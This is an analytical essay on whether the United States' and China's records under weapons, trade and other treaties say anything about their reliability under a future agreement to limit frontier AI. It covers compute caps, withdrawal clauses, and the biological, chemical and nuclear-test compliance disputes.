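# Treaty compliance records of the United States and China as evidence about an AI agreement

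## Why do treaty records matter for an AI agreement?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some researchers want the two governments to sign a binding agreement that limits how far that work goes. No such agreement exists, so neither state has a record of complying with one, but both have records under agreements on other subjects, including missiles, tariffs, disputed islands and carbon emissions. Scholars of international relations use "reputation" to mean what other states infer about a state's future conduct from its past conduct.

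American sceptics tend to say that China signs agreements and then cheats, while critics of the United States say that it keeps its promises only until its policy changes. Either charge, if true, would be a reason not to sign an AI agreement, because such an agreement needs a credible commitment from both sides. A commitment is credible if others have reason to believe that a state will keep it even when doing so is against its interests. Applying either charge to AI also assumes that a government's conduct under a trade deal or a missile treaty is a guide to its conduct on AI, which is far from obvious.

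### The charge against China

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives a blunt version of this argument. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Fairfax, Virginia, which published the essay in July 2026. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

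Dodge and Hochberg think China wants international controls on AI for two reasons. The first is that "Beijing intends to cheat". They expect American laboratories to more or less obey the limits, because the rule of law stands behind a treaty in the United States, but they expect the Communist Party to make sure that nobody in China does. The treaty would then restrain only the United States. The second reason is that China trails in foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most AI products) and in the hardware to run them, so it gains from anything that slows everybody else down while it tries to speed up.

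As evidence from trade, they write that China has consistently taken the benefits of its agreements while using state power to stop its partners from enforcing its obligations. In a note, they cite one example, an article by Robert Atkinson on the decline of the American telecom-equipment industry. For arms control, they cite Germany, which violated the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, and the Soviet Union, whose compliance record they call extremely poor. They add that American institutions ruled out cheating by the United States, so Washington often had to rely on a deceptive opponent to keep its word.

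This case is weaker than it looks, because Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about China comes from trade, while their arms control examples involve other countries. They name no arms control treaty that China has broken. They connect the trade and arms control evidence with the view that politics overrides any treaty where the rule of law is missing. That may be right, but it is not an argument from China's record, since it would count just as heavily against China if it had kept every promise. The German case is also a problem for their argument, because by their own account the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond, which better inspection would not have fixed.

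They also argue that meaningful verification, the collection and assessment of evidence on whether parties are complying, is almost impossible against an adversary. The same AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no change in inventory. Nor, in their view, can anyone inspect or cap computing time, engineering talent or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Yet they recommend strict export controls on the whole supply chain, including chips already in circulation, and US officials could hardly enforce those without a good idea of where the chips are. One can reconcile the two positions up to a point, because blocking a sale requires no access to a Chinese data centre and checking a treaty probably does. (According to a note at the end of the essay, Anthropic's language model Claude largely wrote the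 section that contains the verification argument, and the authors edited it.)

### The charge against the United States

The Chinese case is worded more mildly. In *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (2025), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, breaks trust between states into credibility, predictability and reliability. She thinks mutual suspicion has made credibility impossible to achieve, and writes that Donald Trump's early second-term foreign policy made predictability "a scarce resource".

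Her examples are changes in policy rather than broken treaties: national security strategies that recast China as a rival, expanding export controls, and a trade war. The example closest to AI is from 2024, when the Biden administration opened talks with China on AI while continuing to tighten its controls on AI technology. She complains that a partner cannot rely on US commitments when planning, though she does not say outright that the United States breaks them.

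Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, reported that the US-led framework for AI is widely seen in China as an exclusive system of rules and alliances that uses security as a pretext for containing Chinese development. She argues that Western security thinking treats trust as something that rules and transparency can build over time, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition, so joining an institution with a distrusted partner can look riskier than staying out. If she is right, a US offer of tight inspections might reassure Beijing less than US negotiators expect.

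The two charges concern different risks. Dodge and Hochberg predict that a state will secretly violate the agreement while claiming to comply. Xiao worries that a partner will openly change its mind, perhaps lawfully, since many treaties let a party withdraw, usually after a notice period. Neither charge rebuts the other, and the American rule of law on which Dodge and Hochberg rely would hold US laboratories to an agreement only while the United States stayed in it.

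### What an AI agreement would ask

How much either charge matters depends on what the two states would have to promise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, has published a detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt work towards superintelligence, defined there as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades.

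Scher and colleagues would start by limiting training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Developers in both countries have already passed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and because better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model with the same compute each year.

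The coalition would enforce the ceiling by controlling chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips that few firms make. Governments would find the existing chips, move them into monitored facilities, track every new one from the factory, and check whether operators were training new models or only running old ones. To find the chips, they would use supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

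Restrictions on research are the hardest part of the agreement to check. The coalition would ban work on algorithms that leads towards superintelligence, and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would have to depend largely on interviews and whistleblowers, because they can't track a research idea by serial number or power use. Dodge and Hochberg's worry about unequal enforcement applies most strongly to these restrictions, because whistleblowers need protection from the state they report.

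An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The coalition could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against states that stayed out or broke the rules, and could disrupt their projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states would forgo useful AI capabilities, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the United States would give up its lead, which Dodge and Hochberg think is China's aim. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for such a deal does not yet exist.

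They assume that the two governments have little trust in each other, and they leave each one room to verify the other's compliance by its own means. A bad reputation should therefore matter less, though it would still matter. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In September 2026, Trump put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On either figure, a state that was slow to notice a breach could have very little warning time, meaning the interval between learning that another party has left or broken an agreement and the moment that party's advantage can no longer be countered.

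### From signature to legal obligation

Whether a state has broken a promise depends on what kind of promise it made and how far it had gone towards accepting it.

A state that **signs** a treaty endorses the text and signals that it intends to join. In most modern arms control treaties, signing does not yet bind the state to the main obligations. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, until it joins, the state must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join.

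**Ratification** is the formal act by which a state that has signed a treaty agrees to be legally bound by it. Each country's constitution determines who must approve the treaty. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must vote for it, and a president can sign a treaty that the Senate never approves.

**Entry into force.** A treaty's obligations begin on the day it enters into force, and the text usually sets the condition, such as a certain number of ratifications. A state can therefore ratify a treaty before it takes effect and have to wait for others to do the same. An AI agreement between two parties would normally need both to ratify.

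Governments also make **political commitments**, which are promises to each other that are not binding under international law. Leaders can make one quickly without asking a legislature, and their successors can drop it without breaking any law, though other governments may remember it.

### What the two governments have promised so far

The United States and China have made only modest public promises to each other about AI, and these are political commitments. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Xiao, both sides spoke well of the meeting, but the Chinese delegation wanted to talk about development and US trade restrictions, while the American delegation wanted to talk about safety and Chinese misuse of AI. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the use of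 nuclear weapons. That promise covers launch decisions and does not restrict which models a laboratory may train. By April 2025, the governments had not scheduled a second round of the Geneva talks.

Talks on AI resumed in September 2026, this time as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. At the end of the visit, the two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump told journalists that Saturday that the United States was "not going to be putting on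 brakes".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the incident channel is meant to let either side warn the other quickly when something serious goes wrong, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He described the dialogue as already launched, but said the governments were still establishing the channel. It is unclear whether the round planned for November took place.

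Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for about an hour, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. It was their third meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. The US and Chinese accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI differ. Bessent said the next day that both had accepted that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to guard against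 AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. His appeal concerned AI in general, and the account mentions no agreed rule for armed forces.

On 20 November, Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding or which operations count as major. Such vagueness makes a later charge of bad faith hard to judge, and the charge would be unfair if the accused state had never confirmed making the promise.

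The only formal text from Shenzhen with both leaders' names on it is a peace declaration that also carries Vladimir Putin's name. Its four short points cover the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risk, but not AI, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

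Both governments could keep all of these promises without slowing AI development, because the promises don't cap training compute or restrict research. They also give neither side a right to learn where the other's chips are. They are too recent and too loosely worded to show whether either state keeps its word on AI, so older treaties are the main evidence. After the summit, Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, Global Times, 2026). Dodge and Hochberg similarly suspect Beijing of backing common rules for the sake of a one-sided advantage.

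## How do withdrawal, secret violation and non-ratification differ as signs of unreliability?

A state disappoints its treaty partners when it withdraws with proper notice, cheats, or signs but never ratifies, and critics tend to group these acts together. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Laurence Helfer objected that writers on international relations call all of them "defection". He thought this hid real differences in each act's consequences for the state and in what other governments learn from it.

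### What each act reveals

A state that withdraws from a treaty gives notice and must follow the rules until the notice period ends. After that it is free of them, but it is still responsible for any earlier violations. Its partners learn that it will drop a commitment when its interests or its government change, but also that it will tell them first. Helfer gives some credit for the warning, because treaty monitoring is usually weak and a government that wanted out could often have cheated secretly instead.

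A state that secretly violates a treaty gains an advantage while its partner keeps complying, perhaps for years, in the belief that both sides are doing so. Once the partner finds out, it has reason to doubt the violator's other assurances, including its declarations to inspectors.

Non-ratification needn't deceive anybody, because the partner knows from the start that the other state has not fully consented, and it can withhold its own consent. Sometimes non-ratification shows only that a president could not get the votes. But a government that negotiates many treaties and joins few of them gives others a reason to stop bargaining with it. It also loses influence, because a signatory that has not ratified has less say than a full member in how a treaty develops.

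In an open breach, a state breaks a rule without hiding it and stays in the treaty, so its partner at least knows about the violation. Helfer calls such breaches "noisy" and notes that governments may use them to press for new terms, at the risk of sanctions.

A state may also agree that a court or panel can settle disputes and then ignore a ruling against it, perhaps insisting that the judges had no jurisdiction. That would be a bad sign for any AI agreement under which a panel has to decide whether suspicious evidence amounts to a breach. Leaving a court's jurisdiction for future disputes is milder. In March 2005, after three International Court of Justice cases over foreigners on American death rows, the United States withdrew from a protocol that let the court hear disputes about consular rights. A State Department official said that the United States would still comply with the judgments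 already issued. If it did, it rejected only the court's future authority.

| Act | Is the state still bound? | When does the partner know? | What can the partner do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal with notice | Until the notice ends | On the day of the notice | Prepare; in a two-party treaty, its own duties end too |
| Secret violation | Yes | On detection, if ever | Suspend or end the treaty, if it can show a serious breach |
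| Open breach | Yes | At once | Suspend or end the treaty, if the breach is serious |
| Refusal of a ruling | Yes | At once | Use whatever enforcement the treaty provides |
| Signing without ratifying | Only by the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose | From the start | Withhold its own ratification |

### The law of leaving

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the law on leaving treaties. Article 18 requires a signatory not to defeat a treaty's purpose. Article 54 allows a party to leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.

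Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. The consular protocol had no withdrawal clause, so it is debatable whether the American exit was lawful. A determined state can leave despite this rule. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, though the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and returned within a few years.

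Under Article 60, a state may have grounds to suspend or end a treaty if its partner commits a material breach, meaning that the partner repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A late report is unlikely to qualify. This remedy is of little use against a secret violation, because the injured state has to discover the breach before it can invoke Article 60. A state that simply wants to leave also has an incentive to accuse its partner of a material breach, so it matters who made an allegation and what evidence they gave.

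A state may also plead that circumstances have changed fundamentally, but Article 62 makes this hard. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties that remain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), by Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, suggests that the plea might succeed if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. This may be too hopeful, because people who design AI agreements, including Finke, already plan for this case, so the parties could hardly call it unforeseen.

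Arms control negotiators usually avoid such arguments by writing a withdrawal clause. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union, a party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". It had to tell the other party what those events were, but it alone judged whether they met this standard. So when the United States left in 2002, it did not need Russia to accept its reasons. Other governments may still dispute an exit under a clause like this. Many parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal in 2003.

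### Why states write exit clauses

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments cannot foresee how burdensome a treaty will be in ten years, and a way out lets more of them join and perhaps accept deeper commitments than they otherwise would. The clause also lets states leave if they would otherwise become habitual violators.

When withdrawal is easy, states may threaten to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners, fearing this, put less effort into complying themselves. Negotiators can make withdrawal harder, but if they go too far, they may get no agreement, or one that states break when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. A ban on withdrawal from an AI agreement could therefore turn some future exits into secret violations.

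Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that the average agreement in a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations has a withdrawal provision. States rarely use these provisions. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that states concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had even one withdrawal. In some cases, a government was dropping an obsolete treaty or replacing it with a revised one. Helfer left out treaties between two states, partly because one party's withdrawal ends the whole treaty, as it would end an AI agreement between only the United States and China.

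### How much notice states give

A long notice period makes a sudden exit less profitable. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) suggests this as one way exit clauses might attract members to environmental treaties, since each state has less to fear from its partners' opportunism.

Notice periods for withdrawal vary. According to Finke's survey, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and to New START, the last US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had to give three months' notice. The Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two. Helfer quotes 90 days for the NPT, but Finke's appendix has six months, which appears to be a mistake.

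Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to act by the time the outsider was ready. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed the notice periods in 86 agreements, and Finke reports that four months falls at the 28th percentile, which means that roughly seven in ten require longer notice.

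Finke chose a short notice period for withdrawal to protect members from outsiders, but shorter notice leaves members more exposed to each other. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

### An invented example

Suppose State A and State B have each promised State C to limit AI training. The figures for these states are invented, except for two construction times, which come from Finke.

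State A gives six months' notice of withdrawal and keeps the rules until the notice expires. State B says nothing and starts a forbidden project. State C's inspectors have a 0.2 probability of detecting the project in each quarter, independent of earlier quarters. The probability that the project remains undetected after *n* quarters is 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.64 after six months and 0.41 after a year. On average, C would need fifteen months to detect the project.

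Suppose also that C needs four months to respond by building its own data centre. Finke gives four months as a notice period, not as an estimate of how fast a state could respond to cheating, but it is based on construction time, which is a reasonable stand-in. Against A, C is ready two months before A may do anything forbidden. Against B, the outcome depends on how long B needs to gain a lead that C cannot close. If B needs a year, C must detect the project by the end of the eighth month. Results arrive at the end of each quarter, so C has only two chances to detect it, and the probability of missing both times is 0.64.

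So C is too late in 64% of cases. In 41%, it has noticed nothing by the end of the year, and in the other 23%, it catches B with three months left or none, which proves a violation but leaves too little time to do anything about it. If the inspectors' chance of detection rose to 0.4 per quarter, C would be too late in 36% of cases. The real chance of detection would not stay constant, since a project that survives the first inspections may be better hidden.

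### When lawful exit is the greater danger

Suppose State A has a three-month notice period and, while still in the agreement, lawfully gathers chips and secures electricity so that it can start training on the day the notice expires. If C needs twelve months to respond, which is Finke's figure for the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre, A has nine months alone at the frontier. Finke puts the present American lead over China at about seven months, so a lawful exit on these terms could open a wider gap than today's.

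State B may do worse by cheating than A does by withdrawing, because B has to keep its project small enough to hide. If secrecy stretches the project to three years, C can detect it at any time in the first two and still have at least twelve months to respond. Even if C has only a 0.2 probability of detecting the project each quarter, the probability that it does so within those two years is 0.83. Lawful withdrawal is the greater danger here, because A's notice period is shorter than the time C needs to catch up, and A can work openly at full scale once that period ends.

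Helfer describes a similar worry that Iran could build nuclear facilities for peaceful purposes under the NPT, give 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and then use them to make weapons. Chips might pose the same problem. The plan by Scher and colleagues would gather them in monitored facilities, and a state that left the agreement could take over the facilities on its own territory.

Many investment treaties reduce the risk of sudden withdrawal by barring it for the first ten years and by continuing to protect existing investments after a party leaves. An AI agreement could similarly set a long minimum term, or require a party that leaves to keep its chips under inspection for some time afterward. Either rule would give the other party more warning, provided that the leaving party complied. A government that thinks its survival is at stake might not wait for a two-year notice period to end, and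 acting early would breach the agreement when it could have left lawfully.

### Is lawful exit a mark against a state at all?

Withdrawing under a treaty's withdrawal clause is arguably not a sign of unreliability. The other party agreed to the clause, probably wanted the same right for itself, and received the notice the clause required. Helfer partly agrees. He thinks a state that leaves rarely, follows the procedure and explains its decision may do little harm to its reputation for obeying the law.

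He doesn't extend this to every exit. A state damages itself about as much as if it had broken the treaty when it benefits from its partners' compliance and leaves before its own turn to comply, or when it uses the threat of exit to reopen a bargain it has already struck. Repeated withdrawals and refusals to ratify can also damage a state about as much as a record of violations. He gives the United States as an example because by 2005 it had left or stayed out of a series of widely ratified treaties, some of which it had once championed.

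These are mostly theoretical arguments, but in *Damaged Relations*, Averell Schmidt, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard, tested how states react to withdrawals. He studied 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty while the others stayed. He compared how often treaty members and non-members ratified agreements with that state before and after its exit. Over the following seven years, members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it than they otherwise would have. He found no similar effect among non-members, even though they also knew about the exit.

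So lawful exit harms a state's relations, at least with the partners it leaves. The effect is modest, and it may reflect the partners' resentment as much as their judgement about risk. Schmidt did not test whether a state that has left one treaty is more likely to leave the next.

The objection is right about honesty, since a state that withdraws with proper notice has not lied or broken its word. But a partner in an AI agreement also needs to know whether the other side will still be a party in ten years. On that question, a lawful withdrawal counts against a state, and counts more if the state has left several treaties or gained an advantage from the timing. Helfer's data were not precise enough to show whether the United States withdraws from treaties more often than other countries.

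## How have both states kept the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests?

Outsiders usually learn of a secret treaty violation from a rival government, which may be right but has its own reasons for making the charge. The fullest set of such charges about weapons treaties is in an annual compliance report required by US law. The State Department writes it with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, after consulting the Defense and Energy Departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

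The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (April 2025) separates two grades of accusation. A "violation" is an act or omission that the United States has determined to be contrary to a state's legal obligations. A "compliance concern" means that US officials have reason to believe a state may have broken its obligations but, even with US intelligence, find the facts or the law too uncertain to decide. For political commitments, the department uses the term "adherence" instead of "compliance".

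### China and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. It has no inspectors, but since 1987 members have exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories and other relevant activities. They have also promised to report past weapons programmes. These declarations are political commitments, so a state that leaves something out has not necessarily broken the treaty.

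In 2025, the U.S. State Department found that China "previously engaged in activities with potential BW applications", including research on toxins for potential military purposes, which raises concerns under Article I, the basic ban. It also found that the United States lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated its old weapons programme, as Article II requires. The department did not find that China had violated either article.

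The department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s. It names two production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, and says China reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. China has filed a declaration every year since 1989 but has never listed the two sites or acknowledged an offensive programme. Its declarations also omit research on marine toxins at Chinese institutions. The department adds that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications, which is a judgement about China's ability, not its actions.

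China joined the convention in 1984, so if its programme really lasted until the late 1980s, it secretly violated the treaty for several years after joining. The department's finding does not go that far. Its evidence on production also comes from an earlier period, because it places the work at the two sites before China signed the convention in 1972. (The department is mistaken about the signing, since the government in Taiwan signed for China that year and Beijing joined only in 1984.) For the years when China was bound by the convention and allegedly producing or keeping weapons, the unclassified text gives the department's assessment but no supporting evidence.

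The department is also unclear about whether it thinks China's suspicious toxin research has ended. Its finding describes the research as something China did "previously", but a page later the department writes that Chinese military medical institutions carried out toxin and biotechnology research with potential weapons applications in 2024. Much of this research would be lawful if its purpose were medical or protective, and the department does not claim to know that it had any other purpose.

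American suspicion of China's biological work goes back to the 1993 edition, but the strength of the charge has varied. In 2005 the State Department judged that China kept some elements of an offensive capability in violation of the convention. By 2010 it said only that the available information did not establish that China was doing anything the convention prohibits. The 2018 edition included a BWC profile only for Russia, and the department restored other countries' profiles in 2019, according to a comparison by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group. The 2025 edition repeated the previous year's complaint about Chinese non-disclosure, according to The Washington Times (2025). No 2026 edition appears to have come out, though the law requires one.

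China's government says that it has never developed or possessed biological weapons and that it meets its obligations under the convention. It also points out that the United States has opposed an inspection system that could settle such questions.

The department's finding on Russia is much harsher. It assesses that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme today and violates Articles I and II of the BWC. It can point to President Boris Yeltsin's confirmation in April 1992 that the Soviet Union had run such a programme. It also cites costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once studied viruses as weapons, and a Russian law against disclosing information about the Soviet programme. Nobody in the Chinese government has made an admission comparable to Yeltsin's. In 2025 the department found that Russia and North Korea were breaking the BWC but did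 not make that finding about China, so its compliance report is not proof that China breaks the convention.

### The United States and biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1975. Critics of its later record usually start with 2001.

Negotiators had worked since 1995 on a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations and visits by inspectors to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of US biodefence laboratories and drug companies. The United States broke no promise, because it had never signed the protocol, but its decision helped leave the BWC without inspectors. American officials now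 complain that Chinese laboratories are opaque, though their own government rejected the declarations and visits that were meant to make laboratories more open.

In September 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret biodefence projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had made harmless organisms in it. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified to defeat vaccines.

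US officials defended all three as research into possible threats to the country. Some arms control specialists thought the bomblet went too far. Article I allows members to hold biological agents for protective purposes, but its separate ban on weapons and means of delivery designed for hostile use has no explicit exception for defensive work. It is arguable whether a model built only for testing counts as "designed" for hostile use, and no court or inspectorate has ever decided the question. The United States had also left the projects out of its annual declarations.

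If a Chinese military laboratory had built a germ bomblet, called it defensive and left it out of China's declaration, the State Department would almost certainly have reported a compliance concern, and possibly a violation. The department defines a state weapons programme as a leadership-approved effort to obtain agents for use or potential use as weapons. Under that definition, the American projects were not a weapons programme if their purpose was defensive. But a foreign government cannot observe purpose, and Beijing had as little ability to check the purpose of the American projects as Washington has to check that of Chinese toxin research. On this evidence, the American projects are also best described as a compliance concern.

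Americans learned of the projects because officials told reporters about them. A similar Chinese project would be much less likely to become public this way. The public record may therefore understate Chinese violations more than American ones, though nobody can say by how much, and a lack of reports is not evidence that China committed a violation.

### Chemical weapons

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which entered into force in 1997. China declared former chemical weapons production facilities to the OPCW, but no stockpile of its own. It accepts routine inspections of its large chemical industry and hosts inspectors at sites where the Japanese army abandoned chemical munitions during the Second World War. Japan has to destroy those munitions.

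The main American concern about China in this field is pharmaceutical-based agents, which are medical drugs, such as powerful sedatives and opioids, that could be used as incapacitating weapons. According to the U.S. State Department, the United States raised concerns at an OPCW conference in November 2024 about China's "interest" in these agents and in toxins. Interest alone does not violate the Chemical Weapons Convention. Research on these drugs can have innocent explanations, since doctors need them and the convention lets states use some toxic chemicals for law enforcement. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022), a summary of that year's U.S. report, lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria as the states that failed to meet their commitments under the convention, and does not include China. China denies that it has broken the convention.

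The American failure to comply with the CWC is easier to establish, because the United States never hid it. The convention gave states with chemical weapons ten years to destroy them, until April 2007. The United States obtained the longest extension the treaty allows, to April 2012, but missed that deadline too, with about a tenth of its declared stockpile left. The last two destruction plants, in Pueblo, Colorado, and Blue Grass, Kentucky, finished on 22 June and 7 July 2023, more than eleven years after the extended deadline and sixteen after the original one.

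Failing to destroy the weapons on time was a violation by the State Department's definition, because it was an omission contrary to a legal obligation. The breach was open. The United States had declared the weapons, told the other members that it would be late, and let OPCW inspectors watch the destruction. Residents near the plants had objected to incineration, and Congress made the Pentagon look for other methods, which took years to design and build. In 2011 the members agreed that destruction should continue with extra reporting requirements. Russia missed the same deadline and finished in 2017. Nothing suggests that the White House or the Pentagon was trying to keep a usable arsenal.

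A partner of the United States could reasonably conclude that the US government did what it had promised, at great expense and under inspection, but agreed to a deadline that local politics and engineering problems kept it from meeting. A limit on AI training might face similar delays if it depended on closing or converting facilities by a fixed date. The 2025 report gives the two completion dates but not the deadlines.

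China declared no stockpile under the CWC, so it never faced a comparable test. The American delay in destroying chemical weapons counts against the United States, but it does not show that China would have done better.

### The alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it, and it has not entered into force. Both have signed it, so they have a duty not to defeat its purpose. Each has also declared a moratorium on testing, which is a political commitment. The United States stopped testing in 1992 and China in 1996 (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*).

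The treaty's negotiators understood a nuclear explosion to mean one with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. The treaty therefore allows subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting such a reaction. The United States has carried out 34 of these in Nevada since 1992, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), by the German foreign policy institute SWP.

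On 6 February 2026, a day after New START expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). He accused the Chinese military of hiding its work by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

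*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the treaty. In August 2019, the State Department wrote that China "probably" carried out several nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, which could include permitted ones. The department's 2020 compliance report raised concerns about the zero-yield standard but did not find that China had tested, according to *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (Loftis, 2020). In April 2025, almost five years after the alleged explosion, the department reported no new adherence issues on testing, though it remained concerned about both China and Russia.

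The change within ten months may simply reflect what the 2025 report covered and what was still secret. The report covered events in 2024, and the department said some findings might appear only in its secret annexes. A former senior official told Hansler and Atwood that the government had since declassified the information about the 2020 test.

### The seismic evidence

DiNanno gave few details, but Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, supplied more later that month. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 near Lop Nur, China's old test site. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw called it "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. He said the signal came from a single firing and did not look like typical mining.

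The station belongs to the International Monitoring System, which the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs even though the treaty is not in force. On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that the system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). Eleven days later, he added that it had detected two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart (Floyd, 2026). The system can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Both events were far below that level, and Floyd said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

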